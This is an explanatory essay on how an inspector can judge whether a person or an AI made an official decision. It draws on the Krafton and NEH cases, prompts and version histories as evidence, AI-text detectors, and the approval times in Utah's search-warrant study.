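By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a new game, *Subnautica 2*, and Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying the earnout. According to Stites & Harbison's *Buyer's Use of AI Backfires in Failed Attempt to Avoid $250 Million Earnout*, Krafton's projections implied an earnout of $191.8 million, although Krafton valued the whole studio at only $93.5 million. Kim felt he had been misled into overpaying and worried the earnout would weaken his standing as chief executive. He asked ChatGPT,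 which replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

Kim went ahead anyway and set up a task force, "Project X", to renegotiate the deal or take over the studio with the help of AI advice, according to NDTV's *Gaming CEO Uses ChatGPT To Dodge $250 Million Payout. This Happens Next*. Krafton dismissed three of the studio's executives. The court held that Krafton's reasons were a pretext for avoiding the earnout, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) explains. It also held that the dismissals broke the purchase agreement, according to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. The court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive and gave the studio more time to earn the payment.

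ChatGPT seems to have influenced the plan, but it is hard to argue that it made the decision. Kim had the power to act, he had a motive before he asked ChatGPT, and he carried on after an answer that should have discouraged him. The conversation was useful evidence because it helped show what he was trying to do.

Coverage of the case also shows how a chat log can make an AI look more important than it was. Gioino (2026) wrote in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* that Kim opened ChatGPT instead of calling his lawyers. But according to Stites & Harbison, he had already talked to Krafton's legal and corporate development departments. Because a chatbot may keep every word and a conversation in a corridor leaves no transcript, an inspector who reads only the saved records will tend to overestimate the chatbot's share of the advice.

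### What a prompt shows

A prompt shows what someone asked for and what they gave the AI to work with. Consider three prompts that a caseworker at the benefits office might write:

- "I'm refusing this claim because her savings are over the limit. Make the letter kinder."
- "Here is the application. Should I grant or refuse it?"
- "Write reasons for refusing this application."

The first prompt is good evidence that the caseworker decided, since it contains both the outcome and the reason. An inspector could then check whether the applicant's savings were over the limit. The second shows that the caseworker asked the AI to propose an outcome, but not whether they then thought about its answer. The third is the most ambiguous. The caseworker may have read the file and reached a conclusion, or may just be writing up a refusal that another AI system recommended. The inspector would need to find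 out where the refusal came from.

Fox's prompt resembled the third more than its wording suggests. It was phrased as a neutral question with two possible answers, but he testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and "relate at all" is a very easy test to meet. McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. An inspector could test this by running the same descriptions through the same model with a more neutral prompt, although the company may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

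A prompt also shows how much information the AI had about a case. ChatGPT was given only a short description of each grant, so its answers could not have been based on the full application. If a caseworker pasted in two lines about a claimant with a forty-page file and relied on the answer without opening the file, neither the AI nor the caseworker took the rest of the file into account.

Fox asked ChatGPT to classify, never whether to cancel anything. The rule that a "yes" meant cancellation was not in the prompt and existed only in how he and Cavanaugh used the answers. An inspector who searched the logs for requests to make decisions would have found 1,162 harmless-looking questions about subject matter.

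### Copied text and leftovers

If an AI's output reappears in a later document, someone adopted it. In the NEH case, hundreds of entries matched ChatGPT's output exactly, and McDonald agreed under questioning that Fox appeared to have copied the results. Comparing the two texts is much more reliable than estimating from style alone whether an AI wrote something, because the inspector has the AI's output to check against.

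A letter can match an AI's output, though, even when the words and ideas are the caseworker's. The caseworker might have written a paragraph, pasted it into a chatbot to check the grammar and got it back almost unchanged. Timestamps would usually show whether the caseworker's draft came first. Short standard phrases such as "you did not provide proof of address" can also match by coincidence, so a long or unusual passage is better evidence.

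Even an exact match does not prove that someone copied the text without thinking about it. Fox testified that he agreed with some of ChatGPT's answers. For example, he said a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". But he said this in January 2026, more than nine months after the cancellations, when a lawyer showed him the example. His testimony is decent evidence that he would have agreed if he had considered the grant at the time, but weak evidence that he did consider it.

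When there is no log to compare with, the document itself sometimes shows that a chatbot wrote it. A refusal letter might open with "Here is a more formal version" or end with an offer to adjust the tone. Invented citations are a similar sign. Signs like these are close to conclusive evidence that an AI produced the text around them, and they show that whoever sent the document did not read it closely.

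Prompts, drafts and leftover chatbot text are much weaker evidence about who made the decision, because a caseworker can study a claim carefully and then be careless with the letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbot phrases survive in 2% of letters with a nominal sign-off and 0.5% of letters with a genuine decision behind them, a likelihood ratio of 4. If 200 of the office's 1,000 refusals were nominal, the inspector would find eight letters with leftover phrases, four of them nominal sign-offs and four genuine decisions. Half of those letters would be nominal, compared with 20% of all refusals, so a leftover phrase is worth following up. Of the other 992 letters, 196, or 19.8%, would also be nominal, so the absence of leftover phrases is almost no evidence that the caseworker made the decision.

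Leftovers are also easy to prevent. Whatever Fox's reason for telling ChatGPT to avoid "this initiative" and "this description", the instruction would have made the answers read less like replies to a prompt. It did not always work. ChatGPT's explanation for a project on the history of the plastics industry began "Yes. This description highlights", ran to nearly 180 characters and ended with the hashtag "#DEI". The phrase "this description" and the length both break the prompt's instructions, and the prompt never requested a hashtag. ChatGPT may have ignored its instructions, or Fox may have used another prompt as well. An inspector who noticed the mismatch should ask for the original chat history, which might contain other prompts.

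### What edits show

Many word processors and shared spreadsheets keep a version history, which records what changed, when, and from which account. If a caseworker's account altered an AI's draft, the caseworker probably read at least part of it. An inspector may be able to conclude more, depending on the edit.

Changing "Dear Sir" to "Dear Ms Jones" only requires the caseworker to look at the name. Correcting the applicant's monthly income from £1,900 to £1,090 suggests that the caseworker compared the draft with the payslips. Changing a refusal to a grant, and giving a reason that fits the file, is about the strongest evidence of judgment a version history could contain.

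It also matters which changes people were free to make. About 40 grants survived at the NEH, and McDonald and a colleague had recommended grants to keep, but Fox and Cavanaugh limited what the two could recommend. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, McDonald and his colleague could not rescue any grant related to DEI. They could only recommend grants about the American Revolution, or ones whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration. A history of the lists might therefore have looked like evidence of careful human review, even though the two could not correct any of ChatGPT's mistakes. An inspector should look for edits to the part of the work that the AI did, and for any rule against such edits.

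Version histories have two other weaknesses. They identify accounts rather than people, so if a caseworker has a chatbot shorten a draft and pastes in the result, the history will show a large edit under the caseworker's name. They also don't show whether anyone checked an unedited draft. A caseworker who checks every figure and finds no errors will leave the same version history as one who never looked, so telling them apart takes a file access log or a note of the checking.

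### When no prompt turns up

A missing prompt does not prove that a person made the decision. The government's first 27 documents contained no prompt, although Fox had put the same question to ChatGPT more than a thousand times. The plaintiffs got the prompt's wording from a spreadsheet he had compiled and from his testimony. If he had kept only the finished list, they might never have found the prompt.

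Staff may use a personal chatbot account that the employer cannot search, or a service that deletes old conversations. In other offices, staff may not type prompts at all. The benefits office's AI reads every application automatically, so its instructions would be in the software's settings, and a search of the caseworkers' chat histories would find nothing even if the AI had effectively decided every case. The inspector should ask for those settings and the AI's output log before concluding anything from the search.

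A missing prompt does not prove that someone hid it. McMahon considered a similar question about lost messages from Signal, a messaging app that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used. The plaintiffs asked her to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the government, and she refused. Under the federal rules, a court can presume this only if the messages were lost because someone meant to keep them from the other side, and gross negligence is not enough. She found no proof of that intent, and added that the loss had not harmed the plaintiffs' case because they had won without the messages.

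An inspector is not bound by that rule but would be wise to share some of the judge's caution. If careless offices and dishonest ones lose prompts about equally often, a lost prompt has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The ratio is higher if the office required staff to keep their prompts, and higher still if the gap is selective. Suppose all the caseworkers' chat histories are intact except one, which is missing the week when that caseworker approved 300 refusals. A general failure of record-keeping would be a poor explanation for that gap.

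Organisations may also become less willing to create these records. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's note on the Krafton case, warns that executives' prompts may not be covered by legal privilege and may become evidence in court. Some readers will respond by taking more care over their decisions, but others will just watch what they type. To keep prompts available, an inspector would need a rule, in place before the decisions are made, that requires organisations to use accounts that save prompts.

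## Can AI-text detection show who decided?

When no prompt or draft survives, an inspector can still run the finished documents through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The best detectors are now very good at recognising AI-written English prose of a few hundred words or more. But even a correct result is weak evidence of who made the decision, because people who weigh a case carefully also use chatbots to write up their decisions.

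### How detectors work

To build a trained detector, developers collect texts that people wrote, often from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and texts that language models generated. They train a classifier on both to score how likely a new text is to be AI-written, then choose a threshold above which it flags a text. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI-written ones. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of this kind.

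An inspector can also ask a general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Models have become much better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

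The prompt gives the model one document and no web access. The model has to list the features that suggest a human or an AI author, quote a passage for each, weigh them, and estimate the AI's share of the work from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The model makes separate estimates for the prose (the words) and the ideas (what the author decided to say).

How accurately a model can tell whether ideas came from AI depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol attributed human ideas to AI 23% of the time when asked a bare question, but 2% of the time when given the full prompt. An inspector who casually asks a chatbot whether a memo's ideas came from AI should not expect the published accuracy.

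### How often detectors are right

For their main test, Desai and colleagues used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. People wrote 11,689 of them without AI, and AI alone wrote 16,149. For another 8,539, people supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose. The remaining 50 were stories that people wrote from AI-generated plans.

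Pangram 4.1 detected 96.7% of the fully AI-written documents, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97.3%. Of 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. Pangram's true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.03%, so an inspector who tested 1,000 similar human-written letters would expect less than one false alarm. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly low error rates.

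The models' training data might have included these public datasets, so the researchers also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after they came out. The strongest models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles, but flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Nobody has established who wrote those articles, so the disagreements could be false positives or AI articles that Pangram missed.

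*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a study from the University of Notre Dame, appears to show much worse performance. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of abstracts from 642 published papers. An older version of Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the original 2013–15 abstracts.

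The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gemini had rewritten those abstracts, so the detectors correctly flagged AI use. Karr and colleagues treat the flags as a false-positive risk because a student who polishes their own argument with AI may be following the rules, but would still be punished if a university acted on every flag. Their prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, which goes further than correcting grammar, so the figures may overstate the risk for someone who only fixes spelling.

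They also had Gemini write new abstracts from the body of each paper, which lets us compare drafting with polishing. For the 2023–25 papers, Pangram flagged 97% of the drafted abstracts and 80% of the polished ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. GPTZero's ratio was about 1.8, but it missed 15% of the drafted abstracts. A flag from either detector is therefore good evidence that AI worked on the wording, but weak evidence that it did most of the writing. Tools that disguise AI text by rewriting it sharply reduce detection, so the lack of a flag does not prove that a person wrote a document.

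Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, tried to measure how much of a text AI had changed. They trained a detector on pairs of texts from before and after AI editing to estimate, for each word, whether AI edited it and how heavily. The total amount of editing is the share of words edited multiplied by the average intensity of the edits. The total would be 0.2 if AI lightly reworded 80% of a memo, at an intensity of 0.25, or if it wrote 20% of the memo from scratch, at an intensity of 1. An inspector would want to know which had happened, especially if that 20% was the paragraph explaining a refusal.

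When MixDetect compares an edited word with an unedited one, it correctly picks out the edited word about 88% of the time. That is good enough to suggest where to look, but not to prove who wrote a particular sentence. MixDetect also can't mark words that AI removed. If a caseworker's draft said "I'm not sure this savings figure is right" and a chatbot cut the sentence, the finished memo would contain no trace of that doubt.

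### Short memos, templates and second-language writers

The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, and none of the 24 datasets consisted of case notes or official letters. A caseworker's memo may be two sentences long, which gives a detector very little text to analyze.

Templates can also mislead a detector. If a legal team wrote a letter's standard paragraphs in 2015 and the caseworker adds only a name and an amount, a detector's result mostly reflects the legal team's prose. If a manager generated the template with a chatbot, a detector might flag every letter, including those from caseworkers who never use AI. The inspector should remove the standard text before testing, though that may leave little to test.

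In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from measurable features of a text, such as its length, range of vocabulary and readability. The detectors did well on the kind of text they had been trained on, but much worse on other kinds of text and on the output of other language models. The features that best separated human from AI writing in a benchmark were also the most sensitive to subject matter, formatting and length. Pangram and the latest language models are far more sophisticated and may not fail in the same way, but nobody should assume that their near-zero error rates carry over to case notes.

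An inspector can test the detector on the office's own archived memos. Those from before November 2022 are very unlikely to contain chatbot text, so almost all flags among them are false positives. The inspector could also have a chatbot write memos about similar cases and see how many the detector misses.

Early detectors were strongly biased against people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Current detectors seem far better. The 9,687 human documents that Pangram correctly identified as human-written appear to include 657 essays by English learners. But those are student essays, and detectors could perform differently on a terse case note by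 a second-language writer.

Relying on a flag can also be unfair, even when the flag is correct. A caseworker who is less confident in English has more reason to have a chatbot polish their memos, so a detector will correctly flag more of those memos, even if the caseworker reads every file. An inspector who treated flags as evidence that someone just signed what the AI decided would suspect this caseworker more than a careless colleague who writes fluently without a chatbot.

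There is less evidence about other languages. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive test because they suspected that some had been affected by machine translation. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written documents in 24 languages and found that two prose detectors, including Pangram 4, caught 82% to 85% of them. These rates are clearly lower than those for English, so inspectors can expect to miss more AI writing in offices that work in other languages.

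### Who had the ideas?

If AI wrote a memo, the caseworker may have told it exactly what to say or asked it to come up with the reasons. A detector that analyzes only the prose cannot tell which happened, so Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to analyze only the ideas.

A language model first reduces each document to an outline, a list of points that each have a short description and a label for their role, such as "evaluation". To train IdeaLens, the researchers outlined about a million web documents, paraphrased the outlines to remove any remaining original wording, and had IdeaLens predict whether Pangram had labelled each original document human or AI. Because the outlines kept almost none of the original prose, IdeaLens had to learn from the documents' content. The researchers also trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents to check that any difference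 in results came from the outlines.

IdeaLens tends to attribute a point to AI if the point's details would fit any similar subject, if it is stronger than the evidence supports, or if it leaves out drawbacks. Human points more often include details that matter to the conclusion. For example, one human reviewer mentioned that a camera's battery hatch cannot be opened when the camera is on a tripod.

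To test whether IdeaLens follows ideas, the researchers had AI write documents from increasingly detailed plans. For plans taken from human documents, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the results when the plan was little more than a topic, but only 7% when it was a full outline. For plans taken from AI documents, it flagged more than 96% at every level of detail. Pangram 4 flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines of human documents, which was correct about the prose, since AI had written it.

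A caseworker who puts an AI's reasons into their own words produces the opposite combination, AI ideas in human prose. There is very little data on this. The researchers recruited 17 computer science graduate students and academics, gave them outlines of short AI-generated stories, and had them write 50 stories in person. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in 34 of the 50 stories (68%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), while Pangram flagged only 8%. IdeaLens generally missed stories in which the writer had followed the outline but added their own events or details, and it is debatable whether the ideas in those stories still came entirely from AI.

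Desai and colleagues gave the same 50 stories to general-purpose models. Gemini 4 Argon recognised the AI ideas in 30% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 98%. Fable 5.2 did not mistake the ideas in any of 229 fully human documents for AI ideas. The result is remarkable, but it rests on one small set of short stories, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on case notes.

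Case notes may well be harder to classify. Most refusals follow from rules, and "her savings are over the limit" is the same idea whether a person or an AI thought of it. A dull but conscientious memo written by a person might also resemble AI ideas, because it would give standard reasons that fit many applicants. IdeaLens is also unreliable in close cases. When the researchers outlined each document five times, its verdict stayed the same for only about half of those near the threshold.

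### Why AI ideas are not an AI decision

In August 2026, Pangram flagged an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI". The *Journal*'s opinion editor defended the piece, saying nobody could doubt it was his "genuine opinion". IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas were AI-generated, although Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Even if the prediction is right, Druckenmiller could have read the argument, agreed with it and decided to publish it.

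Either the caseworker or the AI could have made the decision to refuse, no matter which of them wrote the text of the refusal and which came up with the ideas in it.

| Ideas | Prose | How the caseworker could have decided | How the AI could have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Reads the file, refuses the claim and writes up the reasons | Sees the AI's "refuse" and makes up a justification without opening the file |
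| Human | AI | Reaches a conclusion and tells a chatbot what to write | Accepts the AI's "refuse" unread, picks a standard reason and has a chatbot word it |
| AI | Human | Checks the AI's reasons against the file, agrees and rewrites them | Rewrites the AI's reasons without checking them |
| AI | AI | Reads the file, agrees and approves the AI's memo word for word | Approves the AI's memo without reading the file |

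The main difficulty is that a detector examines the reasons, not the decision. The decision may be a single word, "refuse", which doesn't show who chose it.

Some AI systems do not write text. A credit score like SCHUFA's, or a red rating for a job applicant, could determine every outcome in an office where people write all the letters themselves. A perfect detector would correctly classify the prose and ideas in those letters as human, and an inspector who relied on it would wrongly conclude that people had made the decisions.

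Text detection is more useful for finding other records. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company whose AI had written a text. One model, Fable 5.2, was almost always right about stories, news and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it was right only 35% of the time about those by models from eight other companies. If the benefits office's system uses an OpenAI model but a memo looks like the work of Anthropic's Claude, the caseworker may have used another chatbot on the case. The inspector could then ask for that conversation, which would be much better evidence about the decision than the memo's style.

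### Estimating the share of AI writing in an archive

To judge what an AI-written memo shows about who made a decision, an inspector needs to know how much of the office's writing is AI-assisted. The inspector can estimate this without determining who wrote any particular document.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a collection of texts as a mixture of human and AI writing. Let α be the unknown share of AI texts. For each text x, P_human(x) is the probability that a human writer would produce its pattern of words, and P_AI(x) is the probability that an AI would. The likelihood of the whole collection is then:

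L(α) = the product, over all texts x, of [(1 − α) × P_human(x) + α × P_AI(x)]

The estimate is the value of α that maximizes L(α). Researchers get the two probabilities from reference collections of text, one written before ChatGPT and one they have an AI write on similar subjects.

A simplified example with one word and invented numbers shows how this method can estimate the share of documents written by AI without identifying which ones. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human memos and 5% of AI memos, and an inspector finds it in 260 of an office's 10,000 memos, or 2.6%. If α is the share written by AI, the likelihood is highest when (1 − α) × 1% + α × 5% = 2.6%, which gives α = 40%. The inspector can estimate that AI wrote about 4,000 of the memos.

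But the word would not reliably show which memos AI wrote. Of the 260 memos that contain it, AI would have written about 200 and people about 60. Another 3,800 AI memos would not contain it. The estimate works because small differences in word frequency add up over thousands of documents, though they barely matter in a single one. The real method uses many words at once, which makes the estimate more precise.

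Liang, Izzo and colleagues applied it to peer reviews for four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and from reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors' replies. An inspector might look for a similar pattern, such as more AI writing in weeks with heavy caseloads. Finding one would justify investigating those weeks, although people who read every file also have more reason to use AI for the writing when they are busy.

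Later figures are higher. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* and estimated that by late 2024, up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases was written with AI assistance. In autumn 2026, Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 newly published peer reviews from 47 journals, and Pangram flagged 770 of them, or 49%, as AI-generated. These reviews came from different fields and Pangram judged each one separately, so the rise since 2024 is only a rough measure of growth.

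Of these examples, peer reviews are the most like an official's reasons, because a reviewer has to assess someone's work and justify a recommendation. Figures for internal office memos are much harder to get because outsiders can rarely sample them, and an inspector would have to make an estimate for each office. For long documents, running a good detector on each one and counting the flags would now be simpler than using the mixture method. The mixture method could still be useful for memos too short to judge individually, if the office has enough of them and the reference collections contain the same kind of writing.

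### How much an AI-written memo adds

AI drafts every refusal letter in the benefits office, so the inspector can't tell who decided by finding AI text in the letters. Suppose caseworkers must also write a memo explaining each refusal they approve, and are allowed to use a chatbot to write it.

As before, suppose that 200 of the month's 1,000 refusals were nominal sign-offs. Suppose also that AI text appears in 95% of the memos for nominal sign-offs, because someone who has not read the file has little to write from, and in 65% of the memos for genuine decisions, because chatbots save time. These percentages are invented, but 65% is plausible given the figure for peer reviews. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 65, or about 1.46.

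| | Nominal sign-offs | Genuine decisions | Probability that the sign-off was nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text in the memo | 190 | 520 | 27% |
| No AI text in the memo | 10 | 280 | 3% |
| All refusals | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Finding AI text in a memo raises the probability that the sign-off was nominal from 20% to only about 27%. An inspector who judged all 710 approvals with AI-written memos to be nominal would be wrong about 520 of them.

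These figures are for a detector that makes no mistakes, so a better detector would not help. A detector that missed 3% of AI text at random, and never flagged human text, would miss the same share in both groups and leave the 27% unchanged. The evidence is weak because so many people who consider a case themselves also use AI to write about it.

In this example, the absence of AI text is more informative than its presence. Only 10 of the 290 memos without AI text are nominal sign-offs, so the probability that a sign-off was nominal falls from 20% to about 3%. That depends heavily on the assumption that people who skip the file almost always use a chatbot. If half of them typed a stock sentence instead, the probability would be 16% with AI text and 26% without it, so AI text would be weak evidence that the caseworker did consider the case.

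AI text also becomes weaker evidence as more people who make their own decisions use AI to write the memos. If only 10% of genuine decisions and 50% of nominal ones had AI-written memos, as might have been true when chatbots were new, finding AI text would raise the probability that a decision was nominal from 20% to 56%. If the figures were 90% and 95%, the probability would rise only to 21%. An inspector therefore needs recent figures from the office in question.

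## When is an approval too fast to have been a review?

Many case systems record when a reviewer opens a case and when they approve it. The gap between the two is the most time the reviewer could have spent on the case in that sitting. If the gap is shorter than the time needed to read the file, the reviewer did not read the whole file in that sitting.

### The minimum reading time

The least time someone needs to read a document is its length divided by their reading speed:

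minimum reading time = number of words ÷ words read per minute

*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a large study of search warrants in Utah, compares the length of police requests with the time judges spent on them. An officer requests a warrant by submitting an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the median approved affidavit had 979 words. The average adult reads non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 studies that the paper cites, so the median affidavit would take about 4 minutes 7 seconds to read. The fastest speed the paper considers is 650 words a minute, slightly faster than people typically scan a text for particular words. At that speed, the affidavit would take about 1 minute 30 seconds.

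An inspector who wants to avoid false accusations should use the higher reading speed. A judge who approved the median affidavit in less than 90 seconds almost certainly did not read every word. One who took three minutes might have, if they read quickly. One who took ten minutes had enough time, but may have spent it doing something else. Approval times can therefore show that someone did not read a document, but not that they did.

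The minimum review time also depends on the length of the file, so a single cut-off for a whole office will misjudge many cases. At 650 words a minute, a 300-word application takes 28 seconds to read, and a 10,000-word file of medical reports takes more than 15 minutes. A caseworker at the benefits office who approved a refusal in each case after 50 seconds could have read all of the application but only about 5% of the medical file. Even ten minutes, which would look careful in most offices, would be too short to read the medical file.

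### Utah's search warrants

Like the caseworkers, the Utah judges had to check an answer someone else had proposed, although no AI recommended it. A judge must decide whether the affidavit shows probable cause, which is a reasonable basis for expecting a search to turn up evidence of a crime. Utah's software logs, to the second, when the judge opens the affidavit and when the judge decides. The authors know of no other state that records the opening. Without the opening time, the time a judge spent on the request can't be separated from the time it sat waiting.

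They analysed 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took less than | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 |
| Withdrawn by police | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 |

These times include preparing the warrant and clicking through the screens, so judges spent less time than this reading. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

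Judges took more than twice as long over denials. In theory denials should be quicker, because a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but has to check every element before approving one. The paper suggests that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. That is plausible, but judges also had to give a reason for each denial, which may account for some of the extra four minutes. Denied affidavits may also have been longer, but the researchers could obtain the text of approved ones only.

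They also read 40 of the affidavits that judges had approved within a minute. One contained nearly 2,700 words justifying a night-time raid in which police would enter without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds. At 650 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 500 words, less than a fifth of the document. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" that did not say whose iPhone it was. That approval is stronger evidence of an inadequate review than its speed alone would be, because the judge missed a mistake that a proper reading would have exposed.

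People were approving things quickly before the software existed. In a study published in 1985, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

### Testing the simpler explanations

Judges and lawyers who saw early results offered several reasons why a quick approval might be legitimate, and the authors tested them.

- **Drink-driving cases.** Requests for a blood test are short and much alike, and the median approval took 1:58. Without them, the median for approvals rises from 2:50 to 3:11.
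- **Resubmissions.** A judge who has already rejected a request may only need to check the correction. Counting first submissions alone, the median is 2:53.
- **Near-duplicates.** Police may file almost identical requests for several suspects. De Figueiredo and colleagues measured how much wording each affidavit shared with every other. When they dropped those with a similarity score of 0.9 or more (1 would be identical), the median fell to 2:38.
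- **Boilerplate.** Each affidavit contains about 188 words of standard text. Without it, the median length is 791 words. The authors also used a language model to pick out only the facts, which had a median length of 465 words.

The test for near-duplicates can't show whether judges read the first request in a group carefully and then approved the rest quickly, because the researchers say they removed the first copy along with the later ones. An inspector could find out by comparing the first request with the later ones that the same judge handled that day.

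Boilerplate matters most, because a judge who knew the form could skip it and go straight to the facts. At the ordinary speed of 238 words a minute, the 465 words of facts in the median affidavit take 1 minute 57 seconds to read, well within the median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds. The real minimum is probably a little longer, because the language model tended to miss some of the facts. The typical approval gave an ordinary reader enough time to read the facts, but not the whole affidavit. The fastest tenth of approvals are harder to defend, because in 57 seconds an ordinary reader gets through 226 words, about half the facts in the median affidavit.

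The researchers acknowledge that they have no true baseline, because nobody knows how long a proper review of a given warrant should take. As a partial substitute, they compared judges with one another. The median time was three minutes or less for about half of the judges, two minutes or less for twenty, and around one minute for a few. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Such comparisons can help an inspector decide whose work to look at first, but they fail if everyone in the office rubber-stamps, because nobody stands out.

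### Three minutes or twelve?

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that the judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary also said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

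The two figures could both be correct. The study's three minutes is a median, meaning that half the reviews took less time and half took more, although KSL called it an average too. The judiciary's 12 minutes is presumably a mean, the total time divided by the number of reviews. If a judge takes 3 minutes over each of nine warrants and 93 minutes over a tenth, the median is 3 minutes and the mean is 12.

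Review times are heavily skewed this way because no review can take less than zero seconds, but a judge can leave one open for days. The longest in the Utah data lasted 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days. Without the 17 longest of the 33,465 reviews, the mean fell from 22:45 to 9:03 and the median stayed at 3:03. The judiciary's figure lies between the study's two means, so it does not contradict the median.

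An inspector should be wary if an office responds to a question about fast approvals by giving its mean approval time. A few review windows left open by mistake can raise the mean by several minutes and hide hundreds of approvals that took seconds. The median is better, and the times for the fastest tenth and fastest quarter of approvals are better still, because nominal sign-offs are most likely to be among them.

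The allegation of bad data is more serious. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, some of the short times would be wrong. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign of this, but concede that they probably could not detect it in their version of the data. In the statement that KSL NewsRadio quoted, the judiciary did not say what inaccuracies it had found. It could help settle the matter by publishing its own medians.

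### Did longer affidavits take longer?

If judges read the affidavits, they should generally have spent longer on the longer ones. For approved warrants, the authors found a correlation of only 0.069 between word count and review time, and 0.066 when they counted only the words in the facts. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between length and time, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They call the result effectively zero.

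The correlation between affidavit length and review time can be close to zero even if judges slow down for every extra word, because it also depends on everything else that makes review times vary, including idle windows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1,000 words for affidavit length and 24 minutes for review time, and that each extra word adds a tenth of a second. An extra 1,000 words then adds 100 seconds, and the correlation is 100 seconds ÷ 1,440 seconds, or about 0.069.

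The paper's regression, which controls for the judge's background, the district, the type of crime and other factors, estimates that each extra word adds about a tenth of a second. That works out to 600 words a minute for the extra text, about the speed of scanning.

Medians are less sensitive to idle windows, and the study reports them by type of crime. The last column below divides the median length by the median time. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the affidavit of median length may not be the one that took the median time.

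| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

Most of these times are close together, and judges took about as long over "other" crimes as over property crimes, even though the affidavits were 254 words longer. But vice cases had affidavits more than twice as long as motor vehicle cases and took nearly twice as long to approve. Judges who paid no attention to the text would not produce that pattern, though vice cases may also take longer because they are more complicated. The Utah data are therefore good evidence that judges approved some warrants without reading them, but much weaker evidence that they usually ignored the affidavits.

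### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

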